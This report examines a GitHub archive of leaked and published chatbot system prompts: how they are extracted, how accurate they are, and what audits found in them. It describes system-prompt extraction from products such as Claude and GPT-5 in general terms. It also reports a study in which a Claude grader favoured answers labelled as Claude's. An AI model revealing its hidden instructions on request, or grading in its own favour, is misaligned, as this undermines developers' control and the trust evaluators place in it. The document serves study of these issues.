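# asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks, a GitHub archive of chatbot system prompts

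## What is the archive, and how is it maintained?

The repository asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks is a public collection of the hidden instructions that AI companies give to their chatbots and coding assistants. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, whose username is asgeirtj, keeps it on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share files. The archive covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and a growing list of other products. It dates from the spring of 2025, and by October 2026 about 70,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it. Most of the files are leaks that outsiders extracted from the products, but some are documents that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published on its own website.

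### System prompts

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave and which tools it has. Users do not normally see it. For an assistant on a public library's website, the developer might write: "You are the help desk of Northfield Library. Today is 3 March. Keep answers under 100 words. Do not give legal advice. To find out whether a book is on the shelf, use catalogue_search with the title." When a visitor asks for a novel, the model receives this text together with the question and uses both to write its reply. The last sentence of the prompt is a very small tool definition, the part of a system prompt that tells the model what a tool does and how to call it. Real definitions can be much longer. In a Claude prompt that Johnson obtained in the spring of 2025, the description of the Google Drive search tool alone was more than 1,700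 words long.

When the developer's text and the user's request conflict, the model is supposed to follow the developer's text. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of what users think of system prompts, gives the example of a prompt that forbids copyrighted content and a user who asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, which the model should refuse. Most of what a system prompt does is more routine. Anthropic, which publishes its own prompts on a page called *System Prompts*, says they give Claude the current date and encourage habits such as a standard format for code. It also says they do not apply to its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends text to Claude. A system prompt is therefore part of a product, and the same model can run elsewhere without it.

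Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and takes a great deal of time and computing. Changing a system prompt doesn't alter the weights, so a company can do it by editing a text file. Neumann and colleagues document that xAI, the maker of Grok, deleted a line about politically incorrect claims from the prompt of its "Ask Grok" function on 9 July 2025, added a similar line on 12 July, and made further changes on 15 July.

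A safety filter is separate software, often a second, smaller model, that checks the user's message or the finished answer and can block it. Its rules do not have to appear in the system prompt, so even a perfect copy of the prompt may not explain why a chatbot refused a request. Companies also publish behaviour policies, which describe how their models ought to act across many products. Collectors want the system prompt because the model receives it during a conversation, while it may never receive the text of a behaviour policy.

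### How texts reach the archive

People usually obtain a system prompt from the product itself. The prompt is part of the model's context, the text that the model processes when it writes a reply, and a model can repeat what its context contains. Someone who gets a product to do this can save the result. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analyses 407 system prompts from Johnson's archive and three other collections, and attributes most of that material to extraction or to reconstruction by enthusiasts.

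Other texts can be obtained without getting a model to reveal them. Some programs include their instructions in a file that anyone with the software can read. In April 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted from one of these, the base instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Sometimes a company publishes the text itself. Anthropic began doing so in August 2024, when it posted three Claude models' prompts, dated 12 July 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*).

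The archive is a GitHub repository, a folder of files stored with the history of changes to them. Each saved change, called a commit, has a date and an identifier that lets others cite an exact version. Patsakis and colleagues cite commit 5d3c769, so readers can check their counts against the same files. Outsiders can propose additions or corrections through a pull request, which the repository's owner can accept or refuse. Users can also star the repository, which bookmarks it publicly, or fork it, which copies it to their own account.

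Johnson obtained some of the texts himself, and as owner he makes the final decision on whether to include what other people submit. Anyone can contribute, according to wombatech.pages.dev's *Repository Overview*, an apparently machine-written description from October 2025. It quotes the archive's front page, which describes the contents as a "Collection of system prompts/system messages/developer messages". Programming interfaces use the last two terms for much the same kind of text as system prompts.

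A more detailed guide for contributors, system_prompts_leaks' *Contributing to the Collection*, is hosted on the documentation service Mintlify. It too seems to be machine-written, and its statement that maintainers will try to verify each new prompt is poor evidence of what Johnson does. It is more useful as a guide to the folders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have one, and a folder called "Misc" holds prompts from other companies' products. Superseded prompts go into subfolders named "old", so readers can compare them with the current versions. Anthropic's folder also has a "raw" subfolder. The raw files appear to stay closer to the model's output, while the ordinary ones are easier to read. Johnson remarked in May 2025 that he kept several files of one Claude prompt because he had struggled to decide how best to share it. *How to read system_prompts_leaks* (2026) explains that people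 who find GitHub awkward can browse by company and product on a companion web page.

### What it holds

Patsakis and colleagues gathered their material between 17 June and 11 July 2026 and counted 231 usable files in the archive. They excluded index pages, licences, build scripts, tool definitions with no instructions in ordinary language, and the tool documentation that comes with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

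Of those 231 files, 31 (about 13 percent) are prompts that Anthropic published, dated from 12 July 2024 to 28 May 2026. The earliest are some ten months older than the archive, so a contributor must have copied them in later. The archive holds both published and extracted prompts for Anthropic's products. The company publishes prompts for its Claude website and phone apps but, as Willison pointed out in September 2026, not for Claude Code or its office agent Cowork. Even for the chat products, the extracted files contain long tool sections that the published versions lack.

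The archive has expanded well beyond chatbots. In April 2026, its one-line GitHub description, as copied by the tracking site Trendshift, listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the search assistant Perplexity. By October, the description also listed Claude Design, Google's coding tool Antigravity, the code editor Cursor and the Chinese chatbot Kimi, among others. Its first word had also changed from "Extracted" to "Documented", which is more accurate given the 31 official files.

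### Growth and upkeep

Johnson created the repository in April or the first days of May 2025. Trendshift's copy from April 2026 lists it as eleven months old, and by early May 2025 it already held a 16,739-word Claude prompt that other developers soon commented on.

The figures below show how the archive has grown. The first comes from Neumann and colleagues, who recorded star counts on the day they collected their data. The later ones, most of them rounded, come from websites that copy GitHub's numbers, including Trendshift, beam's *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks* and Context Awesome's *system_prompts_leaks*.

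| Date | Stars | Forks | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2025 | 7,500 | – | – |
| February 2026 | 30,150 | – | – |
| April 2026 | 37,700 | 6,200 | 17 |
| May 2026 | 40,000 | 6,600 | 21 |
| 5 October 2026 | 68,020 | 11,000 | 25 |
| 24 October 2026 | 70,000 | – | – |

The archive's GitHub stars probably rose fastest in the summer of 2026. *System Prompts Leaks*, an entry in the software directory creatordir-tools.vercel.app, listed 41,600 stars in June and already mentioned Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched on 9 June. By about July the figure was above 55,000, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, which used the archive as its source. Interest in the new model may well explain the jump, but the dates are too imprecise to prove it. Giving a star takes one click, so the count measures attention and doesn't show that anyone has checked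 the files. Only 25 people had contributed to the archive by early October.

On 5 October 2026, beam's *Is asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks still actively maintained?* (2026) described the archive as still maintained but labelled it "stalling", which beam defines as a drop in a project's recent activity score over the previous seven days. The page gave 21 September as the date of the last commit.

Context Awesome, in its copy of 24 October, lists four recent additions or changes:

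- files from Meta's Muse agent (3 October)
- the prompt of Muse Code, for the model Muse Spark 1.3 (4 October)
- an item called ChatGPT Dots (5 October)
- Claude's instructions for making slides, dashboards and documents (9 October)

The first two entries seem to conflict with beam's claim on 5 October that nothing had changed for two weeks. Perhaps beam's data lagged, or perhaps the dates record when someone obtained the texts, and the upload came later. Nobody could have added the 9 October entry by 21 September, so work on the archive continued into October, and any pause lasted two weeks at most.

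### Other collections

Johnson was not the first to collect system prompts. The most popular collection is system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools, which Lucas Valbuena runs under the username x1xhlol and which concentrates on coding tools. In July 2025 it had 65,900 stars, while Johnson's archive had 7,500. A year later it had 142,000, by Augment Code's count. But Patsakis and colleagues found 112 usable files in Valbuena's collection, fewer than half as many as in Johnson's.

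Pliny the Prompter, a pseudonymous hacker known for getting models to break their rules, created CL4R1T4S on 4 March 2025, according to the repository index ecosyste.ms. That was a month or two before Johnson's archive began. In July 2025 the two had almost the same number of stars. Johnson's front page plainly states what the archive contains, while Pliny's is a manifesto for transparency built around the motto "In order to trust the output, one must understand the input." Pliny asks contributors for the model's name and, if they know it, the date of extraction. In the summer of 2026, CL4R1T4S had 66 files, far fewer than Johnson's archive.

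Of the 407 files that Patsakis and colleagues analysed, 341 had no near-copy in another collection. But their test for a near-copy was strict. Two files had to share at least 85 percent of all the different five-word sequences found in either, and two captures of the same product's prompt made a few weeks apart could easily fail. Overlap between collections explains why Neumann and colleagues took only eight prompts from Johnson's archive in July 2025. They worked down from the most-starred collection and dropped any prompts they already had, so the eight are a poor guide to how much the archive then held.

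Context Awesome's copy of Johnson's archive dates from 24 October, too early to show whether the archive has files for models released in November 2026. Pliny posted what was presented as the full Claude Code prompt for Claude Fable 5.2 on GitHub the day Anthropic launched the model, in a file of 953,659 characters with 128 tools, according to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

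## How accurate are the prompts in it?

An extracted prompt can be genuine and still misrepresent a product, for instance because half of it is missing. Checking a file therefore means asking whether its text is real, complete and correctly dated, and whether every user received it. Nobody has answered all four questions for the whole archive. The available evidence makes it unlikely that the prompts were entirely made up, at least for the major chatbots. But most of the text about tools is unchecked, and there is little reason to treat the archive as a record of when companies changed their prompts.

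### How a file can be wrong

A language model writes text that is likely to follow the conversation so far. When asked for its instructions, it may copy them from its context or compose something that only resembles a system prompt. Asking the model whether the text is correct is not a reliable check, because it generates that answer in the same way. In August 2025, one user repeatedly asked GPT-5 whether an alleged copy of its prompt was correct, and the replies ranged from yes to no.

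A text can also be a real prompt that belongs to another product. In July 2025 a user obtained what looked like the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of xAI's model. Willison pointed out in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that Grok might have run a web search and returned the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. This can happen more easily as more leaked prompts appear on public websites.

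The same incident shows how a capture can be incomplete. Grok's prompt apparently contained XML tags (labels in angle brackets), which the app seems to have failed to display properly. Someone copying from the screen would miss anything it didn't show. Some products also add instructions after a conversation has begun. In April 2026 Willison noted that OpenAI's Codex had a feature for pursuing a long-term goal that worked mainly by inserting further prompts at the end of a turn. A copy made at the start of the session would not include them.

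The prompts can be hard to date. A commit can come long after the company wrote the text, as with the archive's copies of Anthropic's 2024 prompts. The model's name doesn't establish the date either, because a company can revise the prompt for an existing model. On 19 November 2025, Anthropic added a passage about rude users to the existing prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so two different files labelled "Sonnet 4.5" could both be accurate.

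Finally, an extracted prompt comes from one person's conversation, and other people's prompts may differ. Even Anthropic's published prompts are templates, with a placeholder for the current date that the software fills in. Tools vary more. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) examines extracted instructions for Claude 4 to use Google Drive, Slack and other workplace services when they were available. Someone who had connected none of these services presumably received a shorter prompt than someone who had connected them all.

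### What collectors do to check

The best account of how collectors check prompts is in *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how well the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products protect users. The researchers took the prompts from six GitHub collections, including 14 prompts from Johnson's archive, and asked the maintainers how they had verified them. Maintainers said they extract a prompt several times in separate chat sessions to see whether the same text comes back, and check that it is internally consistent and plausible for the product.

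Extracting a prompt several times is a good way to test whether the model invented it. A model's output involves some randomness, so an invented text of several thousand words should come out differently each time. If the wording stays the same, the model is almost certainly copying from a fixed source. The test can't show that the source is the full, current prompt, because the model could leave out the same section every time, find the same outdated leak through a web search, or repeat a decoy that the company planted.

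Internal consistency is weaker evidence, because real prompts grow by many small additions and often make competing demands. Patsakis and colleagues found language calling for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of their 407 files. They caution that such pairs need not be contradictions, but a collector who rejected every text that seemed inconsistent would lose some genuine ones. The maintainers' replies are also limited as evidence. Lin and colleagues don't name the people who answered or present records of the repeated runs, so it is unclear whether Johnson was among them or how many of the 14 files from his archive went through these checks.

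In May 2025, Johnson told Drew Breunig, a writer who had analysed the long Claude prompt, that getting Claude to write it out had involved various complications. He said that many of the archive's files of that prompt were attempts to make a readable version. Another file was the closest to the original, but he had added a comment at the top with background and notes on how to reproduce the text.

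This is a sensible way to publish a messy document, and it means some differences between files come from Johnson's formatting. Exact quotations should come from the version closest to the original, and word counts should exclude the comment. Files from the same extraction also can't be used to confirm one another.

Outsiders can test a prompt in other ways. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison tried several ways of extracting its prompt, got the same text each time, and concluded that it was probably the real one. The following month he looked into whether OpenAI was adding hidden instructions when developers used GPT-5 through its API. The model gave the correct date without being given it, so some hidden text had to exist. Another user, Tommy Hughes, had extracted a text that set the level of detail in answers to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison couldn't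 reproduce the extraction. But when he asked GPT-5 about the setting, it answered about 3 out of 10, and he found similar wording in earlier leaks from ChatGPT. He concluded that the text was probably accurate.

These tests are useful because they compare the leaked text with the product's behavior. But they usually confirm only a line or two, and a failed test doesn't prove the text is inaccurate, since models sometimes ignore genuine instructions.

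### Do the collections agree?

If two people extract the same prompt independently and get the same words, both copies are probably right. Lin and colleagues applied this idea to their 88 prompts. For each one they searched the other five collections for files about the same product and measured the overlap in characters:

overlap = 2 × matched characters ÷ (length of first file + length of second file)

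The overlap score is 100 percent for identical files and zero for files with nothing in common, and the researchers kept the highest score for each prompt. Fifty of the 88 prompts had at least one match in another collection. Of those 50, 22 exceeded 70 percent overlap, including 12 above 90 percent, 8 of which were nearly identical at 99 percent or more. The other 38 prompts appeared in only one collection, so readers have to rely on the maintainers' checks to judge whether they are authentic.

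More than half of the matched prompts failed to reach 70 percent, but the formula penalises differences in length severely. In one of the researchers' examples, Claude Opus 4.6, their own file had about 102,000 characters, while another collection's file, which included full tool definitions, had 237,000. Even if every character of the shorter file appeared in the longer one, the overlap would be 2 × 102,000 ÷ 339,000, or about 60 percent, although nothing in the shorter file was wrong. No pair can reach 70 percent if one file is more than about 1.86 times as long as the other. A low score is therefore often a sign that one collector kept the tool definitions and the other did not.

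Low scores can have other causes too. Two copies of GPT-5's prompt overlapped by only 26.1 percent, which Lin and colleagues attribute to different extraction dates and tool settings. In a few cases the closest match was a different generation of the model, such as Grok-2 for Grok-1.

High scores may reflect copying between collections rather than separate extractions. Lin and colleagues describe the collections as independently maintained and treat high overlap as confirmation that nobody fabricated the prompts. But all six collections are public, so anyone can copy a file from one to another or submit the same text to several. If that happened, eight nearly identical pairs would contain only eight extractions, and an error in one would appear in both copies. Lin and colleagues did not trace where the matching files came from.

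Patsakis and colleagues, who face the same problem, found 29 groups of near-copies, covering 66 files, and likewise regard agreement between collections as evidence of accurate capture. Small discrepancies may be better evidence than a perfect match, because two people who extract a prompt on different days should get the same core text with different dates and perhaps different tools. If the incidental details are also identical, copying is at least as likely as independent extraction.

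### Comparing extracted prompts with published ones

Comparing an archived prompt with the version the company itself published is a firmer test of accuracy. This is possible mainly for Anthropic's Claude. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

Patsakis and colleagues compared published and extracted prompts for five Claude models, using the copies of the published texts in Johnson's archive. For each pair they calculated containment, the share of the published text's five-word sequences that appear word for word in the extracted file. Extra text in the extracted file lowers overlap but not containment.

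| Model | Published, words | Extracted, words | Length ratio | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 6.5 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 5.0 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 5.8 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 7.4 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 8.1 | 38% |

Four of the five extracted files contain most of the published wording. The match is probably closer than the percentages suggest, since changing one word in the middle of a text can break as many as five sequences. For Opus 4.7, fewer than 200 scattered word changes would lower containment to 76 percent. A single missing passage of about 900 words would have the same effect, so the percentage alone doesn't show which occurred.

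For Sonnet 4.6, only 38 percent of the published sequences appear in the extracted file. Patsakis and colleagues flag this result as an outlier but don't explain it. Perhaps Anthropic revised the prompt between the dates of the two texts, the extraction came from another Claude product, or the model paraphrased its instructions. Until someone compares the two texts line by line, this file deserves less trust than the others.

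Even the good matches cover only part of each document. The extracted files are five to eight times as long as the published ones and contain, on average, about 17,000 additional words, mostly about tools. Anthropic has not published that material, so it can't be checked against an official version. A close match in the published part makes the rest more believable, because a model that copies one part of its context accurately will probably copy the next part accurately too. But it doesn't prove the rest is real, because a forger could paste in the official text after its publication and invent everything else. An extraction posted before the official text would be much stronger evidence, but Patsakis and colleagues don't report which came first.

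The length ratios are also less reliable than they appear. Lin and colleagues found two copies of the Opus 4.6 prompt, one of them more than twice as long as the other, so the ratio for that model depends on which copy the researchers used.

Patsakis and colleagues don't state which of their four source collections supplied the extracted file in each pair, but the two Opus files in their table are almost certainly from Pliny's CL4R1T4S. The extracted Opus 4.7 file is 6,987 words longer than the Opus 4.6 file. In a separate analysis of Claude prompts from CL4R1T4S, the researchers count 16,946 words added and 9,959 removed between the same two versions, a net increase of exactly 6,987. Johnson's archive may hold identical copies, but the comparison doesn't establish that. Its results are good evidence that people can extract Claude's prompts accurately, but only indirect evidence about the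 archive's files.

Using a published prompt as the standard also assumes that the company publishes what it actually runs. xAI, which posts Grok prompts on GitHub, has not always done so. In July 2025 the company partly blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a line about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. Willison found that the line had never appeared in the prompts xAI had published, and he criticised the company for updating them by hand. For Anthropic, the high containment in four of the Claude pairs suggests that the published texts are close to the ones its models receive.

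### Can the archive show how prompts change?

Patsakis and colleagues give good reasons to be cautious about comparing dated versions of a prompt. An article published by O'Reilly recommends such comparisons, on the grounds that the history of Johnson's repository makes the development of prompts more transparent.

Researchers counted the words added and removed between successive versions of the prompts, so replacing one word with another counts as two changes. The prompts that Anthropic published averaged 1,319 changed words per release for the Sonnet models and 1,424 for the Opus models. The extracted Claude series from CL4R1T4S averaged 15,049, more than ten times either figure. An extracted ChatGPT series averaged 9,632 and a Grok series 1,940. The researchers conclude that extracted series show instability in the leaks and should not be read as a history of what companies changed.

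That is the right default, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the published prompts leave out most of the tool text, which may well change faster than the rest. About 60 percent of the words added between the extracted Opus 4.6 and 4.7 prompts were about tools and procedures, according to the researchers' classifier, and some of those additions were probably real.

But the size of the change is still suspicious. That step removed 9,959 words, about 70 percent of the earlier file, and the two models were released only ten weeks apart. If a collector captured different tools the second time, or saved the sections in a different order, that could produce much of the difference without any change by Anthropic. Neither Patsakis and colleagues nor a reader comparing two files on GitHub can separate these causes.

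The extracted Claude series comes from CL4R1T4S, so the figure of 15,049 words doesn't measure the quality of Johnson's files. But his archive can easily have the same problem, because several people contribute to it and it holds both raw and tidied versions. A change between two files in the archive is more convincing if both come from the same product and were captured the same way. The published prompts are the better record of Claude's core instructions.

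### The disputed GPT-5 prompt

In August 2025, within days of GPT-5's release, a GitHub user and then a Reddit user posted what they claimed was its system prompt. The text listed June 2024 as the model's knowledge cutoff and included an instruction not to end answers with offers such as "want me to do that". Çıtak (2025), in *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak*, reported that users of the discussion site Hacker News questioned whether others could reproduce the text and suggested it might be a decoy. OpenAI had not confirmed it. Çıtak did not identify the GitHub account, so the case is not evidence for or against the accuracy of Johnson's archive.

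One of Çıtak's objections is that OpenAI's launch materials describe a system that routes requests between models, which seems to contradict the idea of a single prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does describe a system in which a fast model answers most questions, a slower reasoning model handles harder ones, and a router chooses between them. Smaller versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit.

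This is a weak argument against the text's authenticity, because somebody could extract a genuine system prompt whether each model has its own or they all share one. The router matters far more to who received the text. Two people who opened ChatGPT on the same day may have been talking to different models, so even a perfect copy from one conversation might not match the instructions in the other.

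## What have journalists and researchers learned from it?

People have mainly learned from the archive how companies turn a language model into a product. Most of the text in the prompts explains how to use tools, while instructions about safety, style and personality take up much less space. Many prompts contain short corrections for particular mistakes. Researchers have used the files to judge how well AI products protect their users, but their ranking of companies is less reliable than its precise figures suggest. The text of a prompt also can't show how a chatbot behaves.

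### Breunig's reading of the Claude prompt

Breunig published his analysis a couple of days after Johnson extracted the Claude 3.7 prompt in May 2025. The prompt had 16,739 words, compared with 2,218 in OpenAI's prompt for o4-mini in ChatGPT. Nearly 80 percent of the Claude prompt concerned tools. The largest part defined 14 tools, and more instructions elsewhere covered searching, citing sources and creating documents. Breunig thought these instructions were kept apart from the definitions because any program can reuse a tool's definition, while the other instructions apply only to the chat product.

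He also noticed lines that looked like hotfixes (small, quick software repairs). One told Claude to number each letter when counting letters, because chatbots were known for miscounting the r's in words like "raspberry". Another told it to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before solving it, since people like to trip up models with altered versions. A third said that Donald Trump had become president in January 2025, three months after the model's knowledge cutoff.

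In a follow-up on Claude 4, Breunig found that the hotfixes in Claude 3.7's system prompt were gone. The new model still counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly, and he concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly fixed the old errors in training. That is plausible, but he gives only this one example, so it's unclear whether the other hotfixes had also become unnecessary.

Anthropic had also added an instruction not to open replies by praising the user's question, which Breunig linked to OpenAI's recent trouble with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 had been told to offer a web search when the need wasn't obvious, but Claude 4 was told to search immediately when a topic was time-sensitive. Anthropic also added an instruction for Claude 4 to refuse work on malicious code.

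The two prompts are good evidence that Anthropic's instructions changed, but much weaker evidence of why. Breunig himself said that his main explanation for the search instruction, that more people were using Claude to search, was a guess. The same caution applies to nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026), which grew out of a collaboration with Breunig. It treats odd lines in the prompts of coding agents as patches for undesirable behaviour and offers conjectures about what went wrong.

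### Press coverage

Few established outlets seem to have named Johnson or his archive. The clearest case is the technology publisher O'Reilly, which republished both of Breunig's posts, including his credit to Johnson for the extraction.

Other coverage has a different or uncertain source. In August 2025, TechCrunch reported on exposed prompts for Grok's personas, including a "crazy conspiracist", but that exposure was separate from Johnson's archive. CFA Institute's *AI Bias by Design* (2025), written for investment professionals, discusses a leaked Claude prompt of 24,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The length and the date, 14 May 2025, fit the prompt that Johnson extracted, but copies of leaked prompts circulate widely, so the paper may have used another copy.

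By May 2026, Kevin Schaul had published a Washington Post article that let readers edit a system prompt and see how the chatbot's answers changed. RC Trust's *understanding the secret commands behind ai* (2026), a research centre's account of the article, mentions an instruction for OpenAI's Codex to avoid talking about goblins, trolls and raccoons unless absolutely necessary. OpenAI reportedly added it after users noticed a preoccupation with goblins. RC Trust doesn't connect any of this with Johnson's archive, and Codex's base instructions come with the software, so a journalist could read them without using the archive.

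*The instructions behind the machine*, published by the company Billions Network, examines about 250 of the archive's files from 12 AI labs and describes their similarities as surprising. The longest prompt was 200 times as long as the shortest, though some of that range must come from what each collector managed to capture.

### What the prompts contain

Patsakis and colleagues analyzed the contents of their 407 prompts, more than half of which came from Johnson's archive. Their software split each prompt into roughly paragraph-sized blocks and labeled each one with the category whose keywords matched it best. By this method, 58.0 percent of the classified words were about tools, 12.4 percent about formatting and style, 7.4 percent about memory and context, and 5.4 percent about safety.

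The labels are often wrong. The researchers checked 48 blocks, six for each of the eight labels, and 35 were correct, or 73 percent. The tools and safety labels were each correct for four of their six blocks. The check was itself automated, so these numbers don't measure how often a human reader would agree.

Still, the main finding is hard to overturn. Even if a third of the words labelled as tool text were really about safety, tools would account for about 39 percent of the words and safety for about 25 percent.

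A bigger problem is that Anthropic dominates the total. Its 97 files contain roughly 900,000 of about 1.66 million words, judging from the averages and rates that Patsakis and colleagues report. The result therefore reflects Claude's long prompts more than a typical company's. The share of tool text also varies by product, exceeding 80 percent in the prompts of coding and autonomous agents, whose job is to edit files and run commands.

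The researchers also counted 4,725 lines with emphatic wording such as NEVER or IMPORTANT. Of these, 639 concerned tools and 56 concerned harmful content, a ratio of 11.4 to 1. I would put less weight on this ratio because the nine categories with reported counts cover at most 2,434 of the lines, which leaves about half unaccounted for. If 100 of those were about harm, the ratio would fall to about 4 to 1. The count would also miss any strict safety rules that companies wrote in ordinary sentences.

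Comparing the five published Claude prompts with their extracted counterparts shows more clearly where the tool text comes from. The word counts for safety and tools below are approximate because they are average percentages multiplied by average lengths.

| | Published prompts | Extracted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 3,080 words | 20,215 words |
| Safety, share | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Safety, words | about 1,060 | about 1,800 |
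| Tools, share | 17.1% | 57.2% |
| Tools, words | about 530 | about 11,560 |

The extracted prompts contain about 70 percent more safety text than the prompts Anthropic publishes. Safety text makes up a smaller share of them only because they also contain more than twenty times as much tool text. The smaller share therefore does not mean that Anthropic's product runs with fewer safety instructions than the company publishes. Some of the additional safety text may consist of rules attached to particular tools, and some may be mislabelled.

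Researchers can also compare different companies' prompts in the archive to look for copying. Patsakis and colleagues found that 54 percent of the five-word sequences in the prompt of RooCode, a coding agent, also appear in that of Cline. Some overlap is expected, since RooCode began as an open-source copy of Cline. Tencent's CodeBuddy had a 50 percent overlap with Cline, and its prompt introduced it in the same words, apart from the name. Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser and Perplexity's browser assistant shared 40 percent. Researchers can't tell from the texts who copied whom, or whether both companies adapted a common source.

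### The AISPA audit

Lin and colleagues asked whether their 88 prompts, 14 of them from Johnson's archive, serve the people who use the products. They judged the prompts on eight dimensions: transparency about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, user autonomy, handling of unsafe requests, harm prevention, and fairness.

The auditors labeled the prompts in spans, usually one sentence long. They gave a span +1 on the relevant dimension if it protects users and −1 if it works against them. For example, an instruction to disclose that the assistant is an AI would earn +1 for transparency, and an instruction to deny it would earn −1. They ignored text that only makes the product work, such as an instruction to save preferences with a memory tool, but labeled any safeguard attached to it.

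First, Claude Opus 4.6 went through every prompt and proposed spans and labels. Six trained annotators then accepted or rejected the proposals and could add spans the model had missed. Finally, three experts reviewed what remained and kept a −1 only if all three agreed.

This left 1,818 spans with 2,420 labels, since a sentence can be labeled on several dimensions. Of the labels, 2,346 were protective and 74 were problematic. The paper's abstract gives a count of 3,249 instructions, but the results section doesn't explain that number, so this report uses the figures from the results section.

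Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (23.9 percent) had one on every dimension. Thirty-four products (38.6 percent) had at least one problematic instruction, though these instructions varied widely. One prompt told the model never to reveal that it was using personal information in its answers, which few users would want. The most common problems concerned user autonomy, often because a prompt told a coding or autonomous agent to carry out its plan without asking for confirmation, which users may want when they leave an agent to finish a job unattended.

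The experts set aside another 29 spans as borderline. Among them was an instruction never to end a conversation or suggest ending it.

Over time, the number of protective labels rose sharply for all three companies that Lin and colleagues followed through six generations of models:

| Company | Earliest model | Protective labels | Latest model | Protective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81 |
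| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 25 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 83 |
| xAI | Grok-1 | 5 | Grok-4.2 | 21 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each had one problematic label across the whole series. xAI had four for Grok-1, six for Grok-2, none by Grok-4 and two for Grok-4.2. But a single file per model can easily miss a short-lived problem, such as Grok's line about politically incorrect claims in July 2025.

Lin and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that protection is becoming an industry norm. But the prompts grew even faster than the protections. Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average prompt in the audit went from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, while the average number of protective labels went from 15.0 to 38.4. The density therefore fell from about 1.7 labels per 1,000 characters to at most 1.3, which suggests that much of the increase in labels came from prompts getting longer in general. The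 lower density doesn't prove that users are less safe, because a prompt can gain a long tool manual and keep its privacy rules.

### Does Anthropic deserve first place?

Lin and colleagues also rank companies by the average number of labels per product. Anthropic is first, with 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones. Amazon follows with 42.0 protective labels, then the coding agent Cline with 39.5. Venice is last, with 2.0 protective labels and 3.0 problematic ones.

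Length is one reason to doubt the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 has 81 protective labels in about 102,000 characters, or 0.8 per 1,000, well below the average for late 2025. The amount of text captured can also affect the count. When published and extracted Claude prompts for the same five models were compared, the longer files had about 70 percent more safety text. A company whose prompts leak in full will therefore tend to rank above one whose prompts leak in part, even if their products are equally protective. The auditors skipped purely functional text, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because tool definitions contain safeguards too.

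Length can't explain Anthropic's very low number of problematic labels, though. A longer prompt has more room for bad instructions, so Anthropic's result is more impressive given the length of its prompts.

The choice of first labeller matters more here. A Claude model proposed the labels for Claude's own prompts, and the auditors' template included the company and product names each time. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that such names can influence a model's judgement. They asked Claude Code to grade answers that all came from the same model but carried different labels. It gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude Opus 3's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's. Instructing it to grade fairly removed the bias.

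This doesn't prove that the same thing happened in the audit. The human annotators could correct the model's mistakes, and in a trial on 20 spans they agreed with one another 93 percent of the time. But rejecting a bad proposal is easier than noticing a missing one in a 100,000-character prompt. If Claude overlooked a problematic line in an Anthropic prompt, the annotators may well have overlooked it too. Lin and colleagues could test this by repeating the first round with models from other companies and with the names hidden. Until someone does, the audit supports the claim that Anthropic's prompts contain many protective instructions better than it supports the exact ranking.

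### From instructions to behaviour

None of these studies shows that a chatbot follows its instructions. Patsakis and colleagues say the effect on deployed products remains an open question. The French telecoms company Orange examined prompts from Pliny's collection in *Understanding What Shapes an AI Model's Responses* and likewise warns that a prompt's content is not enough to measure its influence. The model may ignore an instruction, or its training may produce the same behaviour without one.

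A researcher could test what an instruction does by asking the same model the same questions with the full prompt, with only that instruction removed, and with no system prompt. Each question would need many runs because the answers vary at random, and the graders shouldn't know which version produced which answer. Replacing the instruction with irrelevant text of equal length would also help show whether added text alone changes the answers.

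In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote their own system prompts and tested them on models from four companies. On average, the choice of prompt explained 24.4 percent of the variation in the answers, as measured by a program that compares texts numerically. The effect depended on the task. It was only 1.7 percent for general-knowledge questions, where most prompts lead to the same answer, but 42.9 percent for mathematics problems, probably because the prompts produced different styles of working. The experiment compared whole prompts, some of them written for different tasks, so the results reveal little about the effect of a single line.

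*Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of unwanted habits that models acquire from their training data, repeated its tests after adding the Claude system prompts that Anthropic publishes. The habits became much rarer but did not disappear. The prompts' detailed instructions may have counteracted them directly, though the researchers leave room for other explanations.

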